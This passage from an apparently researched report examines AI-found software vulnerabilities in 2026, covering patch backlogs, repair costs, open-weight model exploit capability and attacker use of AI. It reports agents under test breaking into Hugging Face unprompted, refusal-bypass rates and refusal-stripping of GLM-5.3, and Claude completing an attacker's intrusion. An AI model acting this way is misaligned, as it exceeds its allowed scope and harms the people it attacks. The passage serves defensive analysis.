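Triage is also backlogged. On 15 April, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, gave up its goal of adding a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE entry (NIST 2026).

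According to ITPro, NIST now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a US executive order defines as critical. It still lists all other flaws, but marks them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for analysis. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE has supplied one, so for many flaws the only official rating will come from the software's maker.

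This backlog dates from early 2024, and AI did not start it. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST moved the backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category, though users can email it to request analysis of a particular entry.

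The gap has since widened greatly. NIST averaged about 3,500 entries a month in its record year, and organisations published nearly five times as many in October 2026. A hospital can still learn that a flaw exists, but its staff may have to work out for themselves whether they run the affected product.

### Whether most flaws can be ignored

A long backlog does little harm if most of the flaws in it are harmless. Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, told a conference on 28 October 2026 that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," MeriTalk reports. He wants proof that a flaw could do real damage before he tells anyone to act on it. A flaw that lets a stranger run commands on an internet-facing server can't wait, but one in a system that only employees can reach may be able to. He also said attackers still get into critical infrastructure every day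 with tools they already know how to use.

The record of past attacks supports him, since attackers are known to have used only about 1% of recent CVEs soon after publication. If the same share applied to the 4,458 unpatched flaws in Anthropic's count, attackers would quickly exploit about 45 of them. The true number could well be higher, because Anthropic chose widely used software and about a third of its reports in May concerned flaws rated high or critical.

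US policy already works on this principle. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that federal agencies must follow. CISA has agencies rank flaws by four factors:

- **Exposure:** whether people outside the agency's network can reach the affected machine.
- **Known exploitation:** whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue.
- **Automation:** whether an attacker could automate the exploit.
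- **Technical impact:** what an attacker could do after a successful exploit.

Repair deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, and one stated purpose of the rules is to defer action on low-risk flaws. Agencies must also track which of their machines outsiders can reach, because they need that information to rank flaws by exposure. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require its providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

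In the example of the company with 100 findings a week, ranking accounts for the difference between the team with a harmless backlog and the team with 104 dangerous flaws waiting. The size of a backlog is therefore a poor guide to risk. But ranking alone is not enough, for several reasons.

The first is that CISA's catalogue gives no warning of a dangerous flaw until someone is known to have attacked with it.

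Rankings can also go out of date. Gazlay said his team used an AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which only let an attacker disrupt a service, into one that let the attacker run commands remotely. If attackers can do this easily, some of the flaws at the bottom of the list will move up.

Maintainers know less about who is exposed to a flaw than the organisations that run their software. A bank can check whether a vulnerable library sits on a public server, but the volunteer who maintains the library usually doesn't know who uses it or where, and has to assume that at least some users are exposed. The directive sets the order in which agencies install patches, but someone still has to write them.

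Even the short list is too long for many organisations. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, although any ranking would put these flaws near the top. Gazlay's objection means that far fewer flaws need urgent repair, but organisations were not completing even the urgent repairs before the surge of 2026.

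CISA hopes to use AI for the sorting as well. Gazlay described Gold Eagle, a platform for finding and repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. It is being prepared to handle hundreds of thousands of cases and uses AI to pick out those that deserve attention. AI models tend to overrate the severity of their own findings, so people would need to check such a system against human judgements before relying on it to set flaws aside.

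### Paying people to repair

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of finding and repairing a flaw into four stages: finding a possible flaw, checking it, preparing a fix, and getting the maintainer to review and release the fix. It argues that AI has made the first stage cheap, and that capacity is now scarce in the later ones.

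In a hypothetical example, an AI search produces 100 candidate flaws for $3,000. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends three hours checking each one, which adds $30,000. Half are real, and each of those takes 10 hours to patch, review and release, which adds another $50,000. The total is $83,000, or $1,660 per repaired flaw. If the search were free, the cost per repaired flaw would fall only to $1,600. If the search still cost $3,000 but the AI supplied good enough evidence to cut checking from three hours to one, it would fall to $1,260.

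In open source, volunteers often handle the later stages. The PHP language, which reportedly runs about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws in October 2026 that researchers had found with AI's help. Sundararajan, who works on formal verification at IIT Delhi, recounts that volunteers did much of the patching under pressure because details had leaked before a patch was ready. The patch did not cover older versions of PHP, so someone also had to adapt the fix for sites that still ran them.

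AI companies have started to fund this work. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to prioritize review, patches and adapting fixes to older versions over finding more flaws. They present this advice as an untested deduction.

The closest thing to evidence comes from companies that pay staff to maintain their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws from the Mythos Preview scan by about the same date. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code. The comparison is loose because Anthropic does not say how severe the businesses' flaws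 were, and because employees do not have to report flaws to an outside maintainer.

More funding might shorten the queue for triage well before it shortens the queue for review. A new developer can learn to triage reports fairly soon, but a project will not let a newcomer approve changes to its encryption code in the first month.

### Patches written by AI

AI agents can now write patches without human help, and maintainers have accepted many of them. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet and every patch that PortGPT, a research agent, submitted for older versions of the Linux kernel. Lbath and colleagues, who collected these results, still call repair the least measured part of the field.

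Judging a patch is harder than judging a report of a flaw. Suppose a program crashes when a picture's label gives the wrong size. A bad patch might reject the picture in the report but still let a slightly different one crash the program. The original test and the program's existing tests would all pass. A patch can also break something users depend on or add a new flaw, as the one Anthropic's scanner proposed for cURL would have done. On one benchmark, an AI model working without other tools introduced new vulnerabilities.

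Human patches are imperfect too. In a 2017 study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% did not completely remove the vulnerability. The fairest test of AI patches would compare their failure rate with the human rate on similar code, but Lbath and colleagues report no such comparison.

The best published figure is from OpenAI, whose Defense Factory writes and checks patches for partner organisations. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of its fixes had to be rolled back, which suggests the patches seldom cause problems that anyone notices. An incomplete patch could easily stay in place, though, because software with a partly fixed flaw runs normally until somebody attacks it.

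AI can do some of the checking. On a benchmark of real CVE fixes, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases, but a maintainer relying on such a judge would not know which of its decisions a careful reader would disagree with. For now, AI patches probably save maintainers more time in writing code than in reviewing it, so they help least where review is already the bottleneck.

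Automatic updates have better evidence than most AI tools for getting finished patches installed. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half had the patch after 27 days where updates installed silently, compared with 41 days where users had to act. Projects accepted 65% of the automated security updates offered for libraries they relied on, and 3% of updates broke the build. Even that small share makes operators cautious, because a bad update can cause an outage.

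### Fewer flaws to repair

A team can also keep up with repairs by having fewer flaws to fix. The most thorough way to do this is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification for every input the proof covers, whereas a test runs the program on only one input. For example, a proof might establish that a function never writes past the end of its block of memory.

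Experts used to write such proofs by hand, which took so much labour that they did it only for small, important programs. AI may change that. According to Sundararajan, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had checked over 100 open-source libraries this way and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. Lbath and colleagues appear to describe the same work, and report proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries cannot crash. They grade the evidence as weak because it comes from one vendor's report. The proofs also hold only for inputs up to a certain size.

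A proof also shows only that software meets its specification, which may leave out something important. A hospital records system could be proven never to crash and still let all staff open any patient's file. To prevent this, someone has to write down who may see which file, then check that the mathematical version matches. Sundararajan calls this the "intent capture" problem. A benchmark cited by Lbath and colleagues found models weak at producing code, specification and proof together. Most failures in verified systems have occurred where they connect to unverified software.

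Safer programming languages have the strongest record of any remedy that Lbath and colleagues graded. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 as its developers moved to memory-safe languages. That evidence concerns new code, whereas the old C code where AI keeps finding decade-old flaws would need to be translated. So far, AI systems have translated programs of a few thousand lines at most, and cURL has 178,000. Translation would also not fix most of cURL's recent vulnerabilities, since few of them were memory errors.

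An option that takes less work is to delete code that nobody needs. Researchers who removed unused parts of the Linux kernel reduced the portion exposed to attack by 50% to 85%. Nobody has to find the flaws first, so this adds nothing to the triage queue. It suits systems with a narrow, settled purpose better than general-purpose computers.

### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some machines cannot be patched. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner or factory controller may have closed or stopped supporting it, or the owner may be unable to take it out of service. Every flaw that AI finds in such equipment stays in the backlog until the owner replaces the machine.

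Government guidance advises owners to isolate such systems, for instance by disconnecting them from the internet and limiting which machines can reach them. Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well this advice works. Some evidence supports the related idea of dividing software into compartments. After Google separated websites from one another in its Chrome browser, reports of flaws that let one site reach another's data fell from nine to two in six months, although these numbers are small.

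Faghani's simulation included a similar measure, which weakened the connections between systems by 60%. In the published results for a network built around a few hubs, doubling repair capacity reduced risk more than weakening connections did, although Faghani writes that weaker connections can limit the spread of an attack more than faster repair in such networks. With discovery at eight times its normal rate, the risk score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with weaker connections and 0.623 with both. The results therefore support faster repair where a patch is possible, but owners of unpatchable equipment can only isolate it, replace it or accept the risk.

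## Who else will have the capability, and how attackers use AI now

The third premise is that hostile actors will obtain this ability before defenders have finished the repairs. This had partly happened by November 2026, when anyone could download a model that nearly equalled Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing, while 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. But the AI-assisted attacks that CISA described that month targeted the same kinds of flaws as earlier attacks, though they were faster and aimed at more organisations.

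A test score measures only what a model can do, not whether criminals can obtain and run it, whether they want to, or whether anyone has suffered harm. There is much less evidence on the last two questions.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimates how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. The models also attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take an expert about 20 hours.

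The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

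AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. However, the security firm Irregular also found, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained problems. An attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole break-in may therefore have to wait longer than one who only wants help with an exploit.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and also placed it below Opus 4.8, which was already on sale to the public. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 achieved 38.1% of the attack goals and Mythos Preview achieved 57.2%, according to figures collected by Mosk. So GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, was still well short of Mythos Preview.

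The lag estimated from past models may not hold after a sudden jump in capability. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). That is less than the 90 days software makers usually get to fix a single flaw.

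In October the research organisation Epoch AI put the open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its index of cyber ability (*Open-weight models*). In May it had measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models in general AI ability, so they may be further behind on cyber tasks.

The gap looks smaller for writing exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) reports that on another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview did so in 6%. GLM-5.2 never did. These results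 could fit Epoch AI's longer lag if GLM-5.3 is better at exploits than at other cyber tasks.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter regulation of AI, so it stands to benefit from alarming results about a rival's open-weight model. But besides its own tests, Anthropic cited a September report in which CAISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.3, according to Tom's Hardware.

The results also concern only one developer's model, GLM-5.3. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the same measures. This barely reduces the risk to defenders, because attackers need only one good model and nobody can recall the copies of GLM-5.3.

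Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for new flaws. In one session, Kumari writes, the model found several in a browser's script engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The people in that session were professionals, so amateurs may not get the same result.

### What it takes to run such a model

As released, GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. But a deceptive prompt got past the refusals 64% of the time, and another simple method worked 92% of the time. Anthropic then altered the weights to suppress refusals, and the altered model refused only 6% of harmful requests. Kumari reports that it could still do most of its normal work.

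Computing power is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, and Tom's Hardware points out that an altered GLM-5.3 would need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. A criminal group could still rent the servers, and the running costs are modest. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched or approached.

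Closed models have moved ahead again. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which only selected security specialists may use. According to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, OpenAI reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated critical, although Mozilla's engineers had already searched the code with several generations of leading models.

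If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. Defenders have roughly until then to repair the flaws that only GPT-6 Cyber can find.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

Attackers can also use a model that is poor at finding new flaws, because a patch shows where an old flaw was. Suppose a patch adds a line that checks the size of a picture before the program copies it. Anyone who reads that line learns that earlier versions did not check the size, and can try an oversized picture on a machine that hasn't been updated.

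When open-source software is updated, anyone can read the changed lines of code. Makers of commercial software usually publish only the compiled program, which is meant for machines to run, so an attacker has to compare the old and new versions to work out what changed. This used to take an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can build exploits from compiled programs alone.

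Anthropic reports that its models have largely removed the need for that expertise. Mythos Preview used 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, to build eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also used 18 Firefox patches to build eight exploits that ran an attacker's code. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits with their safeguards switched off, but fewer.

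The danger lasts as long as the patch gap, which can be long on phones. Android uses a modified Linux kernel, so a Linux fix has to pass through several Android versions before it reaches phones. *Aftershock* (2026) examines whether publicly available models can exploit that delay. This is harder than copying a known attack because the model has to determine whether a particular Android kernel has the flaw, work out how to trigger it, and write an exploit that runs from an ordinary app with few permissions.

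### The Firefox test

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested with colleagues at Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could identify the security fixes despite these descriptions.

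The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public on the day that version was released. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that they told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and then gave no further help. The model had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose the flaws and build the attack. The goal was a web page that, as soon as it was opened, would read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

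GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The model failed against Chrome even after the researchers spent about $100,000.

The six successes were not fully independent, because every attack used the same flaw to escape Firefox's sandbox, an isolated compartment that keeps web pages away from the user's files. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that nobody had yet published it, and the model rediscovered it for every version. Each attack combined this zero-day with a flaw revealed by a patch. If Mozilla had fixed the zero-day earlier, all six attacks might have failed. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0, on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

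The repeated rediscovery matters for flaws that are kept secret until they are repaired. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If the same model keeps finding the same flaw, the rate could be much higher among people who use that model. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because one team ran one model on six similar versions of one program.

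The Chrome result shows that a well-defended program can still resist attack, at least from this model on this budget. Leaving Chrome unpatched is still risky, though. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit from two known flaws in eight hours. It cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic had given it public information about the flaws, whereas Epoch AI's researchers made the model they tested pick out the flaws itself.

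Mozilla responded on 29 October with a plan to publish some fixes at different times (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). An attacker may need one flaw to take over the part of Firefox that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox. If Mozilla waits until most users have installed one fix before publishing the other, the attacker has to find one of the flaws without a published fix as a hint. Mozilla also keeps some of its tests private until the update ships, because a test can reveal what triggers the flaw.

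This will be harder to manage as AI finds more flaws. A project with two fixes a month can easily space them out, but one with hundreds must either publish many at once or leave some flaws unpatched for longer.

### A reporter with no coding experience

So far the evidence comes from professionals. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) instead describes how a CyberScoop journalist who could not code tried to find a flaw with two free AI models. One of them, Gemini Flash 3.8, helped him choose a target. He avoided Linux because thousands of specialists had already examined it, and settled on WPIDE, which more than 40,000 sites use as an add-on to the website software WordPress.

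He followed the model's instructions without understanding many of the terms. In six hours he found, tested and reported a flaw that could let an attacker make a logged-in administrator's browser carry out unwanted changes to the site. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

This is a single success, and a reporter whose search had found nothing might not have written about it. It still shows that a beginner can now find a real flaw in software that thousands of people rely on, though not that a beginner can break into a bank. The flaw was in a single add-on, and an attacker would have needed to fool an administrator to exploit it. Otto chose his target partly because experts had examined it less, which is true of a great deal of software.

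He didn't want to harm anyone and reported what he found. He points out that thousands of other people must be discovering that they can do the same, and that some of them "mean harm."

### What attackers do with AI now

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a framework that uses AI to carry out penetration tests, which are practice attacks meant to expose a system's weaknesses. On 30 November CISA issued a broader alert about what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which use a language model to automate stages of an attack. CISA named ARTEX and four others.

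CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks, MeriTalk reports. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. This is strong evidence that attackers use AI, because CISA dealt with the incidents itself. But CISA did not say how many there were or which federal agencies were affected. MeriTalk attributes the incidents only to "malicious cyber actors", without specifying whether these were criminals or states, and describes no losses.

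CISA also said that the frameworks change the "speed and scale" of attacks but not attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. They let attackers go after more organisations and try more ways in. The attackers CISA observed were using AI to do familiar things more often, which counts against a simple reading of the third premise, in which attackers get a powerful model and use it to find new flaws in critical software.

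Attackers who use AI to work faster and at larger scale can do plenty of harm without finding any new flaws. Suppose a gang can try to enter 10 organisations a week, and one in 20 has left a known flaw unpatched. The gang gets into one organisation every two weeks on average. If AI lets it try 200 a week, it gets into 10 a week. Slow patching therefore does more harm when attackers have AI.

Attackers may not need a leading model for ordinary break-ins. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude vague instructions that showed little skill. Claude filled in the rest, looking for exposed services and possible flaws, writing exploit code, checking that it had gained access and collecting data. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer among the best models, and Lawfare argues that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, would now do as well. If so, attackers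 had AI good enough for such break-ins well before GLM-5.3 appeared.

John Harmon, a vice president at the security company Elastic, told MeriTalk that the FBI alert shows how AI helps attackers with limited expertise gain privileged access quickly. He also cited Elastic research in which attackers used stolen passwords and other credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. Elastic sells tools for responding to such attacks, and the eight-minute figure does not measure how much of the speed comes from AI.

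CISA's advice is also familiar. The agency tells organisations to connect fewer machines to the internet, repair high-risk flaws first, use logins that resist phishing and divide up their networks. These measures suit the attacks it describes, in which attackers exploit old flaws faster.

### Attacks with flaws that AI found

One attack that used a zero-day found by AI is well documented. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in has been independently confirmed. No human attacker directed the agents, so the attack isn't evidence of what criminals or states intend.

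CISA's alert and Lawfare's example are weaker evidence for this part of the premise, because both concern familiar kinds of attack.

Attackers have recently exploited some flaws within a day of their disclosure. Digital Today reports that a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, was exploited after 20 hours, and one in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. AI could explain this speed, but skilled people can also work quickly once the details of a flaw are public. Because these attacks followed disclosure, they also do not show that the attackers had found the flaws themselves.

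Public records do not yet show a general acceleration in attacks. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack had not changed noticeably by late 2026. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws at firms with early access to Mythos Preview, compared with other large firms outside China, but that comparison ends in May 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed.

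These records would also miss some of the most important uses. An exploit carries no label showing that AI wrote it, so investigators often need the attacker's files or the AI company's logs to tell. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for misuse, but no AI company can see what attackers ask an open-weight model to do on their own servers.

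## Whether discovery at scale helps defenders or attackers more

By late 2026, both attackers and defenders could search software for flaws with capable AI models. The evidence does not yet support the fourth premise, which is that this leaves attackers better off, at least for a time. After some of the largest US technology firms got Mythos Preview, they published far more flaws in their own products, while the number that attackers exploited stayed about the same. However, this was before anyone could download a comparable model.

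The balance between attack and defence is the cost of breaking into systems compared with the cost of keeping intruders out. A tool that helps both sides shifts the balance towards the side whose costs fall more.

Attackers start with an advantage, because they need only one way in and defenders have to close them all. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), recounts an argument by the computer scientist Ross Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws increases this advantage. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 900, and an attacker finds 10 at random from the original 1,000. The chance that defenders have fixed all 10 is about 35% (0.9^10), so the attacker usually gets in. This calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If both tend to find the same flaws first, the 900 will probably include all of the attacker's 10.

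### What finding one flaw is worth

Reporting a flaw prevents harm if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. It can also cause harm, because the announcement and the patch alert attackers before every user has updated. The value of the discovery is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes. Rescorla's analysis amounts to this formula:

value = p × (C_priv + C_pub) − C_pub

- p is the probability that an attacker would have found the flaw independently.
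- C_priv is the harm from attacks while only attackers know about the flaw.
- C_pub is the harm from attacks after the flaw becomes public, on machines without the patch.

If nobody reports a flaw and an attacker finds it, society suffers secret attacks, followed by public ones once the flaw comes to light. Reporting the flaw prevents the secret attacks but makes the public ones certain.

Suppose C_pub is $1 million and C_priv is $4 million. Reporting the flaw then saves money on average only if p is above 20%. If p is 50%, reporting saves an average of $1.5 million, and if p is 5%, it loses an average of $750,000.

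Rescorla doubted that secret attacks did much extra harm. Attackers who use a secret flaw widely tend to get caught, and he cited an estimate that such flaws become known after about a month on average. He also argued that future harm matters less than present harm. He calculated that even if an attacker would eventually find every flaw, secret attacks would have to raise total harm by 12% to 52% for reporting to be worthwhile, depending on how heavily one discounts the future. He thought such an increase unlikely and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks.

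AI could change every part of this calculation. p rises if attackers use the same tools as defenders, and C_pub rises if models can quickly turn patches into exploits. In the example, doubling C_pub to $2 million raises the break-even value of p from 20% to 33%, so reporting is worthwhile only if p is above 33%. Automatic updates lower C_pub, and a flaw that programmers catch before they release the software has no C_pub.

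Rescorla saw one possible way around the trade-off. Companies could fix flaws in ordinary updates without announcing them. He mentioned persistent rumours that attackers compared old and new versions of programs to find such fixes. AI models can now do this for commercial software, so a silent fix offers much less protection.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The value of p depends on how often people rediscover the same flaw, and researchers have disagreed about that for over twenty years. Rescorla estimated it indirectly, by checking whether the rate of discovery fell as programs aged. Two people will rarely find the same flaw if a program contains a vast number of them, but if it contains only a few, people will often find the same ones and will also start to run out.

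He used a US government database of flaws as it stood in May 2003. For four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no clear decline in the rate of discovery. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. He also pooled 1,391 flaws, knowing this would exaggerate any decline, and estimated that finders would take about two and a half years to discover half of them. That is about 24% a year, which is best read as an upper limit. He couldn't rule out that the supply of flaws was effectively endless and p close to zero.

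On a mailing list that June, another specialist objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that had received too little study.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Andy Ozment used the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins to count how often different people reported the same flaw. The bulletins credited finders for 182 flaws between 2002 and 2004, and Ozment confirmed that two or three people had independently reported 14 of them (7.7%) before Microsoft released a patch. The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report, and the count excluded rediscoveries after the patch. It also excluded anyone who found a flaw without reporting it, including attackers, who would have kept their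 discoveries secret.

Lbath and colleagues cite a later estimate of 5.7% a year for privately held zero-days. Pesoli and colleagues mention a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that zero-days can survive for years, and the 5.7% estimate is consistent with it. The 7.7% figure is not directly comparable with this annual rate, because it covers the time Microsoft took to release a patch, which ranged from 43 to 758 days for the 14 flaws.

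By Rescorla's formula, if there is a 5.7% chance that someone else will find the same flaw, reporting it is worthwhile only if secret attacts before disclosure would do more than 16 times as much harm as attacks after it. But 5.7% is the chance for one year. If that rate stays constant, the chance rises to about 25% over five years, and reporting is worthwhile if secret attacks would do more than about three times as much harm. Much of the code in which AI is finding flaws has been in use for far longer than five years, so reporting those flaws is easier to justify than the yearly figure suggests.

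These estimates all come from a time when people did most of the searching. Ozment thought similar tools were an obvious cause of rediscovery, and people who use the same AI model have very similar tools. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 found the same zero-day for all six versions. But a model's results vary from run to run, as they did in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, so two people who each run a model a few times may find different flaws. Two who can afford thousands of runs probably find many of the same ones. Rediscovery has probably become more common, but no published estimate shows by how much.

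### Whether flaws run out

Ozment also disputed Rescorla's finding that flaws do not become scarcer. He took OpenBSD 2.2, released in December 1997, and traced each flaw through the history of the source code to find when programmers had introduced and fixed it. In 30 months, people found 39 flaws that had been in that version. He tried ten statistical models on the data. Two fitted, and both implied that flaws were becoming scarcer, with about four left by one estimate and about 11 by the other. Ozment cautioned that models without any decline might fit too. A follow-up in 2006 used more data and still found a decline, though it was slower and began later.

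The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD dates from around 1999, so it survived the period Ozment studied and the decades of audits that followed. A discovery rate can fall just because people are running out of flaws they can find with their current tools. A better tool can then uncover many more, for attackers as well as defenders.

### What firms did with early access

The best evidence on how the balance between defenders and attackers has changed comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Mosk, a finance researcher at Queen Mary University of London, studied IBM, which joined in May, and the twelve launch partners, which include Microsoft, Google and Apple. His November 2026 preprint combines the CVE list with 720 entries that appear only in China's national vulnerability database.

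To separate the effect of Mythos Preview from everything else that changed in 2026, Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. He looked at how each group's disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures had tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by half, he would have attributed a doubling to access to Mythos Preview.

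On this measure, access more than doubled disclosures. Each Glasswing firm had been publishing about 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies that access added about 36 more. Disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those of flaws that a test can confirm. This suggests that the firms overcame models' difficulty with flaws that do not crash a program, perhaps because their staff know what the software is supposed to do.

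The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. The typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas publishing old reports would have raised it. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about four to 32 per firm per month.

Part of the increase may have little to do with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk accounted for that release separately, the increase associated with Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China and found a less certain increase of only about 40%. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, so it leaves out the months when disclosures rose most.

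Mosk found that the Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative about as quickly as before. The initiative records when it tells a maker about a flaw and when the maker releases a fix, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also kept up, typically issuing a fix after one day. These figures come mostly from organisations that pay people to make repairs, so they do not conflict with the backlog among volunteers. They also leave out flaws that nobody had fixed or published. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms.

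### Where the outside researchers went

Large software makers also rely on outside researchers, who look for flaws in return for credit and bounties. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and they now had to compete with staff who did when looking for flaws in the Glasswing firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024.

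After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than would have been expected without it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Mosk concludes that they moved to code the model had not reached, which would spread some of the benefit beyond the firms with access.

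The 57% drop is small in absolute terms. Most outside researchers report few flaws, so even those who had concentrated on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer there every two years. These reports may also have been falling before the launch. Outside reports to the firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024, so the firms did not run short of outside help.

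It is also unclear how much the researchers' move to other makers' code helps defenders overall. A company with a security team can make good use of extra reports, but a volunteer project with a long queue may not be able to. Mosk's data show that the researchers made this move, but not whether those makers needed the help most.

### Fewer attacks per flaw, but not fewer attacks

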